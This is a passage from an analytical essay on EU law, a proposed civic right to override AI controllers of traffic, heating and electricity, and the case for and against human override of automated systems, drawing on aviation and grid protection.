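Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already includes a right to contest automated decisions. As Lyons and colleagues describe it, people have a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Exceptions include decisions that a contract requires or that the person has consented to. In those two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

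Article 22 of the GDPR is hard to apply when a controller treats a whole street alike. The GDPR protects people in relation to their personal data, and a controller that disconnects a street because its cable is overloaded may use only the total load on the cable. It would then have made no decision about any resident as an individual. Article 22 would be more likely to apply if the controller singled out households by their smart-meter readings, but not necessarily if an engineer genuinely reviewed each cut. A challenge to the signal plan would face a further problem, because 40 seconds is hardly a significant effect in the legal sense. Even a successful claim over the power cut would come late, because the GDPR normally gives organisations a month to respond to a request.

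Article 86 of the AI Act does not fill the gap, because it excepts the systems in point 2 of Annex III, which are the safety components of critical infrastructure. The article otherwise entitles a person to an explanation when an organisation takes a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output and the decision significantly affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, which gives the wording as of 27 July 2026, still contains the exception after this summer's amendments.

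Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. It has the same exception. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* still showed the exception in August 2026, but that site reproduces the Act as first published, so the amended wording is less certain. The assessment has to identify the groups the system is likely to affect and describe the arrangements for complaints, so the exception means that an operator of infrastructure doesn't have to do either under this article.

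From December 2027, the Act requires that staff who oversee a high-risk traffic controller be able to override it, but it gives the people at the crossing no right to an explanation and doesn't require the city to assess the effect on their rights before using it. If the same city used a high-risk system to help decide a resident's housing benefit, the Act would give her the right to an explanation and require the city to do the assessment.

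Neither article gives a reason for leaving infrastructure out. According to Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, the Commission's original proposal did not include the Article 27 assessment; the European Parliament added it, and member states in the Council contested it. The exception may have been part of the compromise. Or legislators may have been thinking of decisions about one person at a time. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation that called for Article 86, gives credit, insurance, jobs and housing as its examples. A focus on individual decisions would explain the exception in Article 86 better than the one in Article 27, which covers effects on groups.

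Article 85 does apply to infrastructure. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, any person or organisation with grounds to believe the Act has been breached can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces it. The authority has to take complaints into account in its supervision, but the article sets no deadline for an answer and doesn't suspend anything in the meantime. It also covers only breaches of the Act, so a pedestrian could complain that the control room has no working stop procedure, but not merely that the lights make her wait too long.

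### Regulators, ombudsmen and elections

Residents can already take a grievance to a regulator, an ombudsman or their local council, and they can vote the council out. For slow harms, these routes are a good argument against creating new rights. Many of the submitters whose responses Lyons and colleagues analysed wanted to use the existing routes for challenging human decisions, and a special tribunal for traffic signals would probably duplicate the work of a competent councillor. A regulator can also compare all the streets in a city. If the city gives in to whoever appeals, people with the time and confidence to complain may get shorter waits at the expense of those without.

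Elections also suit some of these questions better than appeals do. One driver in the Amsterdam study connected the priority for shared cars with the city's left-leaning politics, and politicians should decide whether shared cars charge first. But voters can't use a ballot to report that a charging point has mistaken a shared car for a private one, and commuters from other towns and children have no vote in the city whose crossings they use.

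Existing bodies also depend on evidence they may not be able to get. An ombudsman can't decide whether a controller chose a street unfairly if the utility can't reconstruct the choice, and one expert told Wilden that most utilities can't. Giving these bodies proper records and deadlines may be a better use of effort than setting up new bodies. But none of them could restore the power before the resident's oxygen battery runs out at 19:00.

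## A proposed civic right to override, and what its simulations show

Mushkani's Right-to-Override, the proposal behind the community-centre simulation, is meant to address both urgent harms, such as a power cut to someone on oxygen, and slow ones, such as a longer wait at a crossing. It would apply to the systems that a city or its contractors run for traffic signals, building management and electricity demand response (paying or obliging customers to use less power at certain hours).

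### Who may stop the controller, and for how long

The scheme has three levels of authority. Level 1, the operator stop, allows a duty engineer to pause the software or switch to a fallback when there is an immediate risk to people or the system. The pause lasts at most four hours, and the operator must log and review it.

At Level 2, the municipal pause, an official designated by the city may suspend the controller's policy for up to 72 hours on grounds of unfairness, poor accessibility or poor service. At Level 3, the civic board hold, a standing board that includes community representatives may stop the policy for up to 30 days if the harm is material, persistent or systemic. A hold requires a public notice and a plan to reduce the harm.

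Under the proposal, an engineer who sees a transformer overheating may act before collecting full evidence if immediate harm is plausible. The official and the board must cite a measurement that has crossed an agreed threshold. Any resident may file a request, but it doesn't stop anything until someone with authority acts on it.

### What triggers an override

Mushkani calls the measurements "monitors" and describes four, including the following three. One is a predicted hazard rate, with a default threshold of 0.0001 per hour, or roughly one hazard every 14 months. Another, with a threshold of 30 minutes, counts the minutes in the past 24 hours when a group has lost accessible service, for example because a lift had no power. A third is an index of service quality, with a minimum that depends on the service. The defaults are illustrative, and Mushkani wants each city to set its own through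 public deliberation.

The remaining monitor, the disparity ratio, is the one that matters most in the electricity simulation:

D = (E[h(g)] / E[b(g)]) / (E[h(o)] / E[b(o)])

Here g is the group that the city wants to protect, o is everyone else, and h is the harm, such as electricity that customers needed but didn't receive. The harm is measured relative to a baseline b, which for electricity is the group's demand, and E is an average. If the protected group loses 12% of its demand and everyone else loses 10%, D is 1.2, which is the default threshold.

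Dividing by demand makes groups of different sizes comparable, but it also hides how bad a power cut is. An override is triggered if one group loses 1.2% and another loses 1%, but not if both lose 50%. Unserved energy is also a crude measure of harm. An oxygen concentrator might draw 300 watts, so a four-hour cut would deprive its user of only 1.2 kWh, less than many households use to cook dinner and run a tumble dryer. Mushkani partly deals with this through a separate trigger for when supply to protected customers approaches a minimum level.

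### How the software switches to the fallback

At each step, the controller proposes an action, such as the green times for the next signal cycle, and a gating rule compares every monitor's reading with its threshold. If all the readings are within bounds, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a mapping agreed in advance determines which of the three levels applies. The software then logs the evidence, notifies the people concerned, applies the fallback for that level, and starts a timer and a review.

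Only fallbacks that have passed simulations and drills are allowed. For electricity, the fallback takes machine learning out of the decision and follows a fixed list of contingencies, so the network can survive the failure of any one component. If the operator still has to cut supply, the cuts rotate between areas under a cap on disparity. They spare some feeders, the local lines that supply a group of customers, because clinics or lifts depend on them. For traffic, the fallback is a fixed-time plan with a walk phase in every cycle and priority for buses on chosen routes. For buildings, it is the set of comfort and air-quality limits that would have kept the community centre warm.

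Mushkani says much less about how control returns to the AI. Read literally, the rule would return control as soon as the monitors were back within bounds, and the AI might then push them out again. Traffic lights could then alternate between two plans. The timer may be meant to prevent this, and the scheme's audit worksheet has a place to record oscillations that staff find in trials.

### The load-shedding simulation

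Load shedding means deliberately cutting supply to some customers to keep the rest of the network running. Mushkani simulates one day of it in 15-minute steps, with a shortage that forces the operator to make cuts. Protected customers have medical or accessibility needs, and everyone else is a general customer. The baseline controller minimises a weighted cost of cutting supply, with weights that disadvantage protected customers. In the other run, the system switches to the fallback when D exceeds its cap or when protected feeders approach their minimum service.

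Total unserved energy is 76.51 MWh in both runs. The two middle rows below show other ways the same shortage could be divided. They are calculated from Mushkani's figures, not simulated.

| Division of the shortage | Protected customers lose | General customers lose | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline controller | 49.72 MWh | 26.78 MWh | 5.61 |
| Exactly at the 1.2 threshold (calculated) | 21.8 MWh | 54.8 MWh | 1.20 |
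| Equal shares of demand (calculated) | 19.0 MWh | 57.5 MWh | 1.00 |
| Right-to-Override | 14.22 MWh | 62.29 MWh | 0.69 |

The override moves about 35.5 MWh of lost supply from protected customers to general ones, whose loss more than doubles. General customers then lose about 1.45 times as large a share of their demand as protected customers do, probably because the fallback reserves some feeders as well as capping the disparity. If the 1.2 threshold protected both groups, this outcome would itself trigger an override.

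Favouring the protected group may well be right, since a few hours without power can kill someone who depends on medical equipment but will only inconvenience most other people. But somebody has to decide who counts as protected, and a frail person who never registered a medical need would be treated as a general customer. The override would make her more likely to lose power.

Mushkani held total curtailment constant to isolate the effect on distribution, so the lower disparity "with constant curtailment" reported in the abstract doesn't show that fairness left efficiency unchanged. On a real network, protected customers share feeders with their neighbours, so sparing a clinic can spare a whole street and leave the operator with fewer places to cut power. The simulation can't show whether that would make the shortage harder to manage.

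The size of the improvement depends just as much on the baseline, whose design puts protected customers at a disadvantage. A utility that already exempts clinics would start from a much lower ratio and have less to gain. All the data are synthetic, and Mushkani presents the results as estimates of relative effects, not as forecasts for any city. The paper mentions tests with other thresholds but doesn't report their results, so it's unclear how much the outcome depends on the choice of 1.2.

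### The heating and traffic simulations

In the community centre, the override removes both hours of discomfort between 20:00 and 22:00. It raises the building's energy use from 6,920.5 to 6,997.5 kWh, an increase of about 1.1%. This looks worthwhile, although the measure seems to count hours and not people, so the measured benefit would be the same for five older people as for fifty.

The result provides little evidence about AI or residents' rights, since staff use the override only to correct a badly timed schedule. It does show that a bounded override can have little downside when the fallback is good.

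The traffic simulation has a four-by-four grid of junctions and one bus corridor. The baseline controller adapts the signals to move as much traffic as possible. The system switches to the fallback when the median pedestrian wait near sensitive sites exceeds 60 seconds, or when the gaps between buses become too irregular.

The median pedestrian wait falls from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds and the mean from 102.8 to 54.6 seconds. Mean vehicle delay rises from 48.2 to 54.2 seconds. The average deviation of buses from their planned spacing falls from 1.59 to 0.87 minutes.

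On these averages, each pedestrian saves 48.2 seconds and each vehicle loses 6.0, so the override reduces total waiting only if there are fewer than about eight vehicles for every pedestrian. At the hypothetical crossing described earlier, with 900 drivers and 40 pedestrians an hour, the override would add 5,400 seconds of delay for drivers each hour and save pedestrians about 1,930. A city might still prefer the override, but it would have to decide, independently of the simulation, to put pedestrians first.

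The reported mean wait for pedestrians is also puzzling. The fallback limits a pedestrian's red light to 60 seconds, so people who reach the kerb at random moments should wait no more than about 30 seconds on average. The reported mean is almost twice that. The figure may combine the waits at two crossings, but Mushkani doesn't explain it.

### Why the fairness guarantee fails

Mushkani supports the scheme with a mathematical guarantee, Lemma 1: if the fallback keeps the protected group's loss rate to at most τ times the general group's at every step, where τ is the cap (1.2 by default), then the same limit holds for the two groups' loss rates over the whole period.

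This is not always true. The counterexample below is original analysis with invented figures. The two groups have equal demand during the day, when the shortage is severe. At night, the shortage is mild and most demand comes from general customers.

| | Protected: demand | Protected: loss | General: demand | General: loss | Ratio of loss rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 10 MWh | 5 MWh (50%) | 10 MWh | 5 MWh (50%) | 1.0 |
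| Night | 2 MWh | 0.1 MWh (5%) | 40 MWh | 2 MWh (5%) | 1.0 |
| Total | 12 MWh | 5.1 MWh (42.5%) | 50 MWh | 7 MWh (14%) | about 3.0 |

At each step, both groups lose the same share of their demand, yet over the whole period the protected group loses about three times as large a share as the general group. This happens because most of the protected group's demand falls during the day, when everyone loses half their supply, while most of the general group's demand falls at night, when cuts are light. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

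The mistake in the proof is in adding up the steps. Adding the inequalities gives a statement about the sum of the loss rates. The lemma needs a statement about total losses divided by total demand, and the two differ when demand changes from step to step. The bound that does follow is

D over the period ≤ τ × (S_g / S_o)

Both S_g and S_o average the general group's loss rate over time, but S_g weights each step by the protected group's demand, while S_o weights it by the general group's own demand. In the example, S_g is 42.5% and S_o is 14%, so even a cap of 1.0 allows a ratio of about 3.

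The lemma holds when S_g and S_o are equal, which happens if the two groups' demands stay in fixed proportion or if the general group's loss rate stays constant. It also holds if S_g is smaller than S_o, because the protected group then uses most of its power when cuts are light. A network operator can't count on any of these conditions. Clinics use much of their power by day, whereas homes often peak in the evening, and shortages vary from hour to hour.

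Checking the running total wouldn't be enough to restore the guarantee. In the example, the ratio is still 1.0 when night begins, so the check would find no problem. Even if the operator then spared the protected group completely and put all 2.1 MWh of the night's cuts on general customers, the overall ratio would be about 2.9. To stay under the cap, the operator would have had to forecast the night's demand and cut the protected group's power less during the day.

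The simulated ratio of 0.69 is unaffected, since Mushkani calculated it from the losses in that run. But a city couldn't promise residents a fair result over a week just because its software enforces the cap every 15 minutes. People may disagree about whether the outcome in the example is unfair, since the operator treated both groups alike whenever it made a cut. A city that adopts D therefore has to choose a measurement period as well as a threshold.

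### How much power residents would have

In the three simulations, monitors trigger the fallback for electricity and traffic, and staff intervene in the community centre. Mushkani doesn't simulate a resident's request, an official's decision or a meeting of the civic board, so the results support automatic fairness limits more than they support a civic right.

This leaves most of the power with whoever chooses the monitors, thresholds and fallbacks. Residents' organisations have a say in that choice through the Deliberative Audit Method, the other half of Mushkani's proposal. Before a system goes live, the city and these organisations agree on roles and protected services, then work through scenarios using past data and maps. The controller runs in shadow mode to test the monitors and alerts. Operators and community groups rehearse emergencies in tabletop exercises and agree on rules for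 escalation, and the worksheet records any dissent. The city then decides whether to go live and publishes its reasons. After an incident, a blameless review looks for causes and assigns corrective work.

Mushkani tried parts of the proposal with a steering group of city staff and leaders of organisations for older people, disabled people and tenants in subsidised housing. The group helped identify protected services, reworded the monitors and tested the escalation rules in tabletop exercises. It didn't endorse any of the numerical thresholds or supply operating data. Its involvement makes the list of harms more credible, but didn't test whether residents could use the power to override in an emergency.

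A resident who suffers a harm that nobody thought to measure would be in a weak position, because the official and the board must cite a monitor that has crossed its threshold. The scheme therefore has the same blind spot as the controllers it supervises. Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026), in *Governing What the EU AI Act Excludes*, identify a related gap, in which a signal controller and a grid manager each meet their own obligations while a resident suffers from their combined effect. Monitors that watch one system at a time could miss this. Their proposal includes a way to contest such effects across agencies, but they haven't evaluated it in use either.

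The levels also differ in speed. Mushkani limits how long each stop may last but sets no deadline for deciding on a request. A civic board is unlikely to assemble, examine the evidence and vote before a resident's oxygen battery runs out, so only the duty engineer could help her in time. If a decision on the signal plan took a week, the pedestrian would wait less than ten extra minutes over that week, so the slower levels suit that case well.

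A real public stop works very differently. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that anyone can press an escalator's stop button without justifying it. But an abrupt stop can injure riders. Washington's transit authority at first didn't publicise its buttons because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

### What has happened to the proposal since

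Mushkani posted the paper in September 2025, promising to release the simulation code and data and leaving field trials to future work. There seems to have been no revision, release, trial or published reply since, so nobody outside the project appears to have checked the figures or tried the scheme on a working system.

*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis, proposes a later design that puts more weight on deliberation. Standing panels of 12 to 18 paid residents and stakeholders would normally meet four times a year, with extra sessions after events such as a cluster of complaints. They could recommend that the city pause, revise or withdraw a system. On paper, they have less power than the earlier civic board, which could impose a hold itself. The thesis concerns AI that cities use to assess and redesign public space, so it doesn't extend the electricity or heating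 simulations.

The thesis gives individual residents somewhat more recourse. They could contest a particular output, ask for a pause when a city uses a system beyond its approved purpose, and trigger a review of the whole system when harms are systematic. Mushkani says these routes should have time limits but doesn't propose any.

Mushkani warns that such a scheme could fail if organised interests capture the panels, members tire of the work, or a city completes every workshop and audit without changing a decision. To guard against this, Mushkani ties each document to a named office, a trigger and a remedy, but acknowledges that no city has yet taken the framework through a full cycle of buying a system, running it, handling complaints and retiring it.

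## The case for limiting human override

The stops and appeals described so far may not make a city any safer if the people who hold these powers miss faults or make things worse when they step in. Two arguments start from this worry and lead to different rules. The first is that an organisation shouldn't count human oversight as a safeguard until somebody has shown that it works. People who make this argument don't object to overrides that do work. The second is that nobody, not even a well-trained operator, should be able to override certain protections, because a wrong override would do too much harm or because nobody has time to decide.

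### What automation leaves people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic statement of the problem, considers industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can. Operators are left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that includes some of the hardest.

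The operator also gets less practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and sets it swinging around the target. After months of only watching the computer, an experienced operator may be a novice again. In the community centre, a caretaker who hasn't touched the heating valve for years might open it too far, wait, find the hall too hot and then close it too far. Heating changes slowly enough that this does little harm, but similar swings could burst a high-pressure water main. People also tend to take over when something is already wrong with the equipment, so they need more skill than usual.

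Automation also leaves operators knowing less about the plant's current state. Bainbridge describes operators of manually controlled plants arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has to act without that preparation.

Watching for faults is also hard. Studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making staff keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a heating coil slowly clogs, the controller opens the valve a little wider each day and the hall stays at 21 °C. Nobody notices until the valve is fully open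 and the temperature starts to fall.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the organisation installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and now wants the operator to check them. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she writes. The objection is convincing when the operator has to second-guess a calculation that uses more measurements than anyone can follow. It is much less convincing for the caretaker who hears people in the hall at 20:00, because he is acting on information the controller doesn't have, not checking its arithmetic.

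Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. She doesn't conclude that plants should do without them. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they so rarely have to step in, and that expense is awkward for an organisation that automated to save money.

### Oversight as a false assurance

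Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, extends the argument from control rooms to law. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on algorithms in government. Many concern decisions about individuals, such as whether to hold a defendant before trial. Twenty of the policies restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise the discretion of staff, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the term.

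Green finds that most research contradicts the assumption behind all three approaches. People are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they accept bad recommendations and reject good ones. Automation bias persists even when people are trained and told to check the machine. This is a problem for clause (b) of the EU's Article 14, which requires only that staff be able to remain aware of the bias.

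Green also argues that ineffective oversight does harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it can change the sentence, in which case it needs to be accurate, and a judge's discretion doesn't make it accurate. He also objects that oversight rules shift blame to the staff on duty.

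The same thing could happen with traffic signals. If a controller makes F dangerous errors a year and staff catch a fraction q of them in time, the number that get through is

F × (1 − q)

An ineffective override can leave people less safe than no override, because it can lead a city to approve a controller it would otherwise reject. Suppose a city will accept at most 10 dangerous errors a year, and a cheap controller makes 40 (invented figures). The city approves it, assuming that staff will catch 90% of the errors and only four will get through. If staff catch only 20%, 32 get through. To meet the city's limit, staff would have to catch at least 75%.

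Green would still let governments use algorithms with human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then be able to review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the system without democratic approval. He leaves open how far better design could improve oversight. One promising method is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's.

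His evidence doesn't fully apply to infrastructure, because a judge may learn months later, or never, whether overriding a risk score was a mistake, while an engineer who opens a valve can watch the temperature respond. Bainbridge notes that people controlling a process by hand often get enough feedback within seconds to correct their own errors. The demand for proof still applies, and an infrastructure operator can meet it more easily than a court can, by feeding simulated faults to the control room and counting how many the staff catch.

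### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

The other argument concerns protections that even skilled people can't overrule, and proof that operators are usually right wouldn't settle it. Aircraft makers have disagreed about such protections for decades. In a fly-by-wire airliner, computers sit between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail, so the software can keep the aircraft inside its "flight envelope", the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it flies safely.

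Airbus uses hard limits. Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues (2017) list the main ones for normal operation in *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm*. The pilot can't bank beyond 67°, raise the nose beyond 30° or, with the flaps and landing gear retracted, pull more than 2.5 g (two and a half times the force of gravity). The software also limits the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, because too steep an angle makes the wing stall and lose lift. Boeing prefers soft limits, which make the controls heavier as the pilot approaches the limit but let the pilot exceed it by pushing harder.

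Both designs protect the aircraft and everyone aboard from the pilot's mistakes, such as pulling up so sharply in a panic that the wing stalls. A soft limit also lets the pilot override it if the designer made a mistake.

Aviation Today (1999) presented the dispute through John Lauber of Airbus and Ron Rogers of the Air Line Pilots Association, a union. Pilots on Rogers's side cited a China Airlines Boeing 747 that went out of control over the Pacific in 1985 and fell about six miles. The crew experienced 5 g during the dive, which tore off parts of the tail, but they regained control and landed in San Francisco. Rogers wanted Airbus to add a button that pilots could press twice, with each press allowing an extra half g, up to 3.5 g. The structure should withstand about 3.8 g.

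Lauber replied that Airbus's protections would have given up height to regain speed before the aircraft went out of control. He feared that another half g could turn an approaching stall into a real one, and said there were no data to support training pilots to use such a button. A hard limit can also help a pilot act decisively. With a mountain ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back without having to judge how close the wing is to stalling, and the aircraft will add thrust and climb at the best angle.

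When either a mistaken override or a mistaken refusal can destroy the aircraft, the earlier calculation requires pilots to be right more than half the time. Rogers had in mind a pilot who can see the ground coming and has little doubt about what to do. Lauber was thinking of the average pilot, who might rarely exceed 1.25 g in a career. Neither gave figures for how often pilots would use the button correctly.

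Regulators have accepted both hard limits, which pilots cannot override, and soft limits, which they can. The US Loss of Control Joint Safety Implementation Team's *Implementation Plan for Flight Envelope Protection in New Airplane Designs* (2003) asked manufacturers for protection "using hard or soft limits". The US aviation regulator, the FAA, writes special conditions for designs that its ordinary rules don't cover. Its *Special Conditions* (2018) for the Airbus A330neo describe an angle-of-attack limit that the crew cannot override. Its *Special Conditions* (2024) for the A321neo XLR require the protection, when working, to prevent a pilot's manoeuvres from causing a stall. They also require a conventional stall warning for any failure of the protection that Airbus can't show to be extremely improbable.

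### Interlocks and automatic load shedding

A safety interlock blocks an action unless some condition holds. A washing machine's interlock keeps the door locked while the drum contains water. At a road junction, a separate device can monitor the lamps and switch the signals to a flashing mode if two conflicting directions get a green light together. It protects road users from faults in the software or wiring and from a wrong command by the control room. Staff lose nothing useful, because nobody has a good reason to show both greens, whereas a pilot might one day have a good reason to exceed 2.5 g.

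The interlock gives the AI no extra power by limiting the staff, because it limits the AI too. It can be a simple electrical device with no AI in it, so Article 14's requirement for a human override wouldn't apply to it. Sharma and Pursiainen point to an international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that covers using non-AI safety functions for equipment that AI controls.

Bainbridge advises designers to check the effects of people's actions, because this leaves people free to choose their method, unless the order of the steps matters. An interlock at a road junction should therefore block green signals for conflicting traffic and allow any timing that avoids them. If it allowed only approved timing plans, engineers couldn't hold a long green for an evacuation. Technicians have to disable interlocks for some maintenance, and then need another protection, such as closing the junction.

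Automatic under-frequency load shedding protects a whole power network. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. If it falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse and can black out the entire network. Relays at substations measure the frequency and cut off blocks of customers as it falls past preset thresholds.

Ignoring any help from reserve power, the frequency at first changes at a rate of

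df/dt = −f₀ × d / (2H)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, d is the shortage as a fraction of the generators' total rated capacity, and H is the number of seconds their stored energy could supply that capacity. In an illustrative case, a 50 Hz network has a 10% shortage and an H of five seconds, so the frequency falls by 0.5 Hz every second. If the first relays act at 49 Hz and generators start disconnecting at 47.5 Hz, the relays act after two seconds. Without them, the generators would start disconnecting after five seconds, which is barely enough time for an operator to read the alarm.

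Load shedding of this kind guards against the operator's delay more than against bad judgement. It protects the network's customers, including most of those it disconnects, who would otherwise lose power in the larger blackout. Unlike the rotating cuts in Mushkani's simulation, which go in 15-minute steps, it leaves no time to choose whom to spare. A resident who depends on an oxygen concentrator can't veto the relay, but engineers can leave her feeder off the shedding list beforehand, and staff can reconnect her once the frequency recovers.

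Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### Authority that changes with the situation

Some writers would let authority depend on the situation, rather than choose full automation or an override for everything. Bainbridge's advice already varies with the time available. Equipment that is simple and cheap to shut down can shut itself down, and people can handle a shutdown by hand if they have several minutes to work out what is wrong. In intermediate cases, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised until they are automatic.

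Sharma and Pursiainen call their version "bounded autonomy" and argue that neither full automation nor simple human override is enough. AI can fail when events go beyond what its designers modelled, and people under stress narrow their attention and cope less well with complexity. They match each of four kinds of oversight to the tasks it suits.

A storm that damages a power network could involve different levels of human control. In the first seconds, fully automatic protection stops the failure from spreading. AI adjusts the parts of the network that are still running steadily, while staff watch and can interrupt. A person must approve each major step in restoring supply, because re-energising a line could kill a repair worker touching it. Senior staff set the priorities, such as whether a hospital or a water-pumping station comes first.

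This is a sensible allocation, but the paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It also barely addresses who decides that the situation has changed. A cascading failure with a new cause is too fast for people and unlike anything the AI was trained on, so it should be fully automated by one criterion and under human command by another. Operators also need time to go from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose the moment, according to researchers cited by Bainbridge.

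### When the limit itself is wrong

Supporters of human override reply that every hard limit is also a human decision, made by an engineer, perhaps years earlier, without seeing the emergency. Bainbridge agrees that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems. She couldn't say how they compared with operators' errors, because people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish it, partly because the figures were hard to interpret. Lauber himself conceded that Airbus's designers had probably not foreseen every circumstance.

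A limit can be wrong because an assumption no longer holds. Lombaerts and colleagues note that Airbus's limits are fixed in advance and don't account for ice or damage. A wing with ice on it stalls at a much smaller angle than a clean one, so the plane could stall while still inside the limit. An override wouldn't help, because the pilot needs a stricter limit. The FAA's 2024 conditions require Airbus to verify that its stall protection works when there is ice on the wings. Lombaerts and colleagues propose software that recalculates the limits during flight. They tested it with airline crews in a simulator and found that it helped significantly, but such software adds the risk of estimating the limits wrongly.

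The case for override is stronger when a sensor is faulty. If the angle-of-attack sensors freeze at a high reading, the software may push the nose down to prevent a stall that isn't happening, and a pilot who can see the fault needs a way to stop the software. Airbus's design partly allows for this with a backup mode called alternate law, which takes over after certain failures and removes every limit except the one on g-force. But the computers have to detect the failure first, and they may not if several sensors give the same wrong value.

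For load shedding, the reply supports regular checks of the relay settings instead of an override. Before most houses in a suburb had solar panels, engineers may have set a relay to disconnect that suburb during a shortage. On a sunny afternoon the suburb may now supply power to the grid, so cutting it off would deepen the shortage. No operator could work this out and intervene in two seconds. Bainbridge's conclusion that people solve problems better without time pressure suggests that operators would be good at checking the settings beforehand. The objection therefore justifies an override where people have time to use one, and elsewhere a duty to keep the limits up to date.

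### What each argument would accept

To satisfy Green, a city would have to test the override with the staff who will be on duty, at the hours they work, and publish how often they catch a fault in time. A procedure manual or an on-screen stop button wouldn't be enough. If the staff do badly, the city could give them better alarms and more practice and then retest them, or choose a controller that is safe enough without them.

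Supporters of hard limits need evidence about the limits themselves. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2023) for the A321neo XLR are a useful model. They set six conditions for limits that stop a pilot from leaving the flight envelope "inadvertently or intentionally", whether or not the pilot can override those limits. The pilots' union that Rogers had worked for supported the conditions, although they don't require an override. The infrastructure examples in the table are invented.

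| FAA's condition for a limit | What it might mean for infrastructure |
|---|---|
| It doesn't unduly restrict normal or emergency manoeuvres | Engineers can still hold a long green for an evacuation |
| It starts to act in a way that suits the situation and doesn't fight the pilot | A valve slows down as it nears its limit instead of jamming |
| Slightly overshooting it isn't dangerous | Frequency can dip below the first threshold without generators disconnecting |
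| It copes with expected turbulence and doesn't impede recovery from wind shear | Ordinary swings in frequency don't cut anyone off |
| Several limits acting at once don't conflict | Frost protection and overheating protection can't send a valve opposite commands |
| Once the aircraft is outside the envelope, it doesn't hinder recovery | Relays don't disconnect customers again as staff restore supply after a blackout |

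The last condition matters most to people who distrust hard limits, because it assumes that the protection will sometimes fail. Boeing asked Europe's regulator, EASA, to go further and have designers plan for an aircraft ending up far outside the envelope through "unforeseen events" (EASA, *Comment Response Document*, 2021). The aircraft would then have to either respond normally to the pilot or recover by itself. EASA accepted Boeing's comments only in part and left the wider proposal for later rulemaking.

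Under either argument, the community centre's caretaker could still turn the heating back up at 20:00, because a mistake would waste only a little energy. A hard limit might reasonably stop him from disabling the boiler's flame sensor, which shuts off the gas if the flame goes out.

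## What an override needs in order to work

The caretaker who hears people in the hall at 20:00 can still act too late. He has to notice the problem, find the cause, choose a response and carry it out, and then the equipment needs time to react. An override is fast enough only if

t_notice + t_diagnose + t_decide + t_actuate + t_settle < T_harm

T_harm is the time from the controller's wrong action, not from the alarm, to the harm. Settling ends when the equipment has responded enough to stop the situation from getting worse.

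### Two time budgets

The table below compares the hall with an invented road underpass. In the hall, harm begins when the room falls below 20 °C, the lower limit in Mushkani's fallback. With the illustrative heat loss used earlier and 0 °C outside, that takes about 58 minutes. In the underpass, a controller switches off a drainage pump during a storm because electricity is expensive at that hour. Water flows in at 50 litres per second, and the sump under the road has room for 6,000 litres, so the road starts to flood after 120 seconds. The times for each stage are assumptions for slow cases, not averages.

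| Stage | Heating in the hall | Pump in the underpass |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 30 min (the caretaker walks round every half hour) | 40 s (the water reaches an alarm) |
| Diagnose | 10 min | 60 s |
| Decide | 2 min | 20 s |
| Actuate | 1 min | 10 s |
| Settle | 5 min | 15 s |
| Total | 48 min | 145 s |
| Time to harm | 58 min | 120 s |
| Result | Passes by 10 min | Fails by 25 s |

The hall passes only because the caretaker makes his rounds often enough. If he made them once an hour, the total would rise to 78 minutes and the override would fail. A faster valve would make almost no difference.

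In the underpass, staff spend 80 of the 145 seconds diagnosing and deciding. A button that starts the pump at full speed, whatever the cause, would save most of that time. If staff needed only five seconds to decide, the total would be 70 seconds, well inside the limit. The operator could also enlarge the sump or fit a float switch that starts the pump automatically.

Average response times are misleading because a control room that averages 110 seconds will still let the road flood if it takes 125 seconds one night. The time budget also holds only if staff aren't already dealing with several other failures.

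### The emergency-stop tradition

Factory engineers have long designed for people who have no time to diagnose a problem. *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard ISO 13850, sets out the principles of the emergency stop, usually a red button. Its most useful rule for infrastructure is that nobody should have to consider the consequences before pressing the button. This saves time by removing most of the decision, but it makes the designer's job harder because pressing the button must never create a new hazard.

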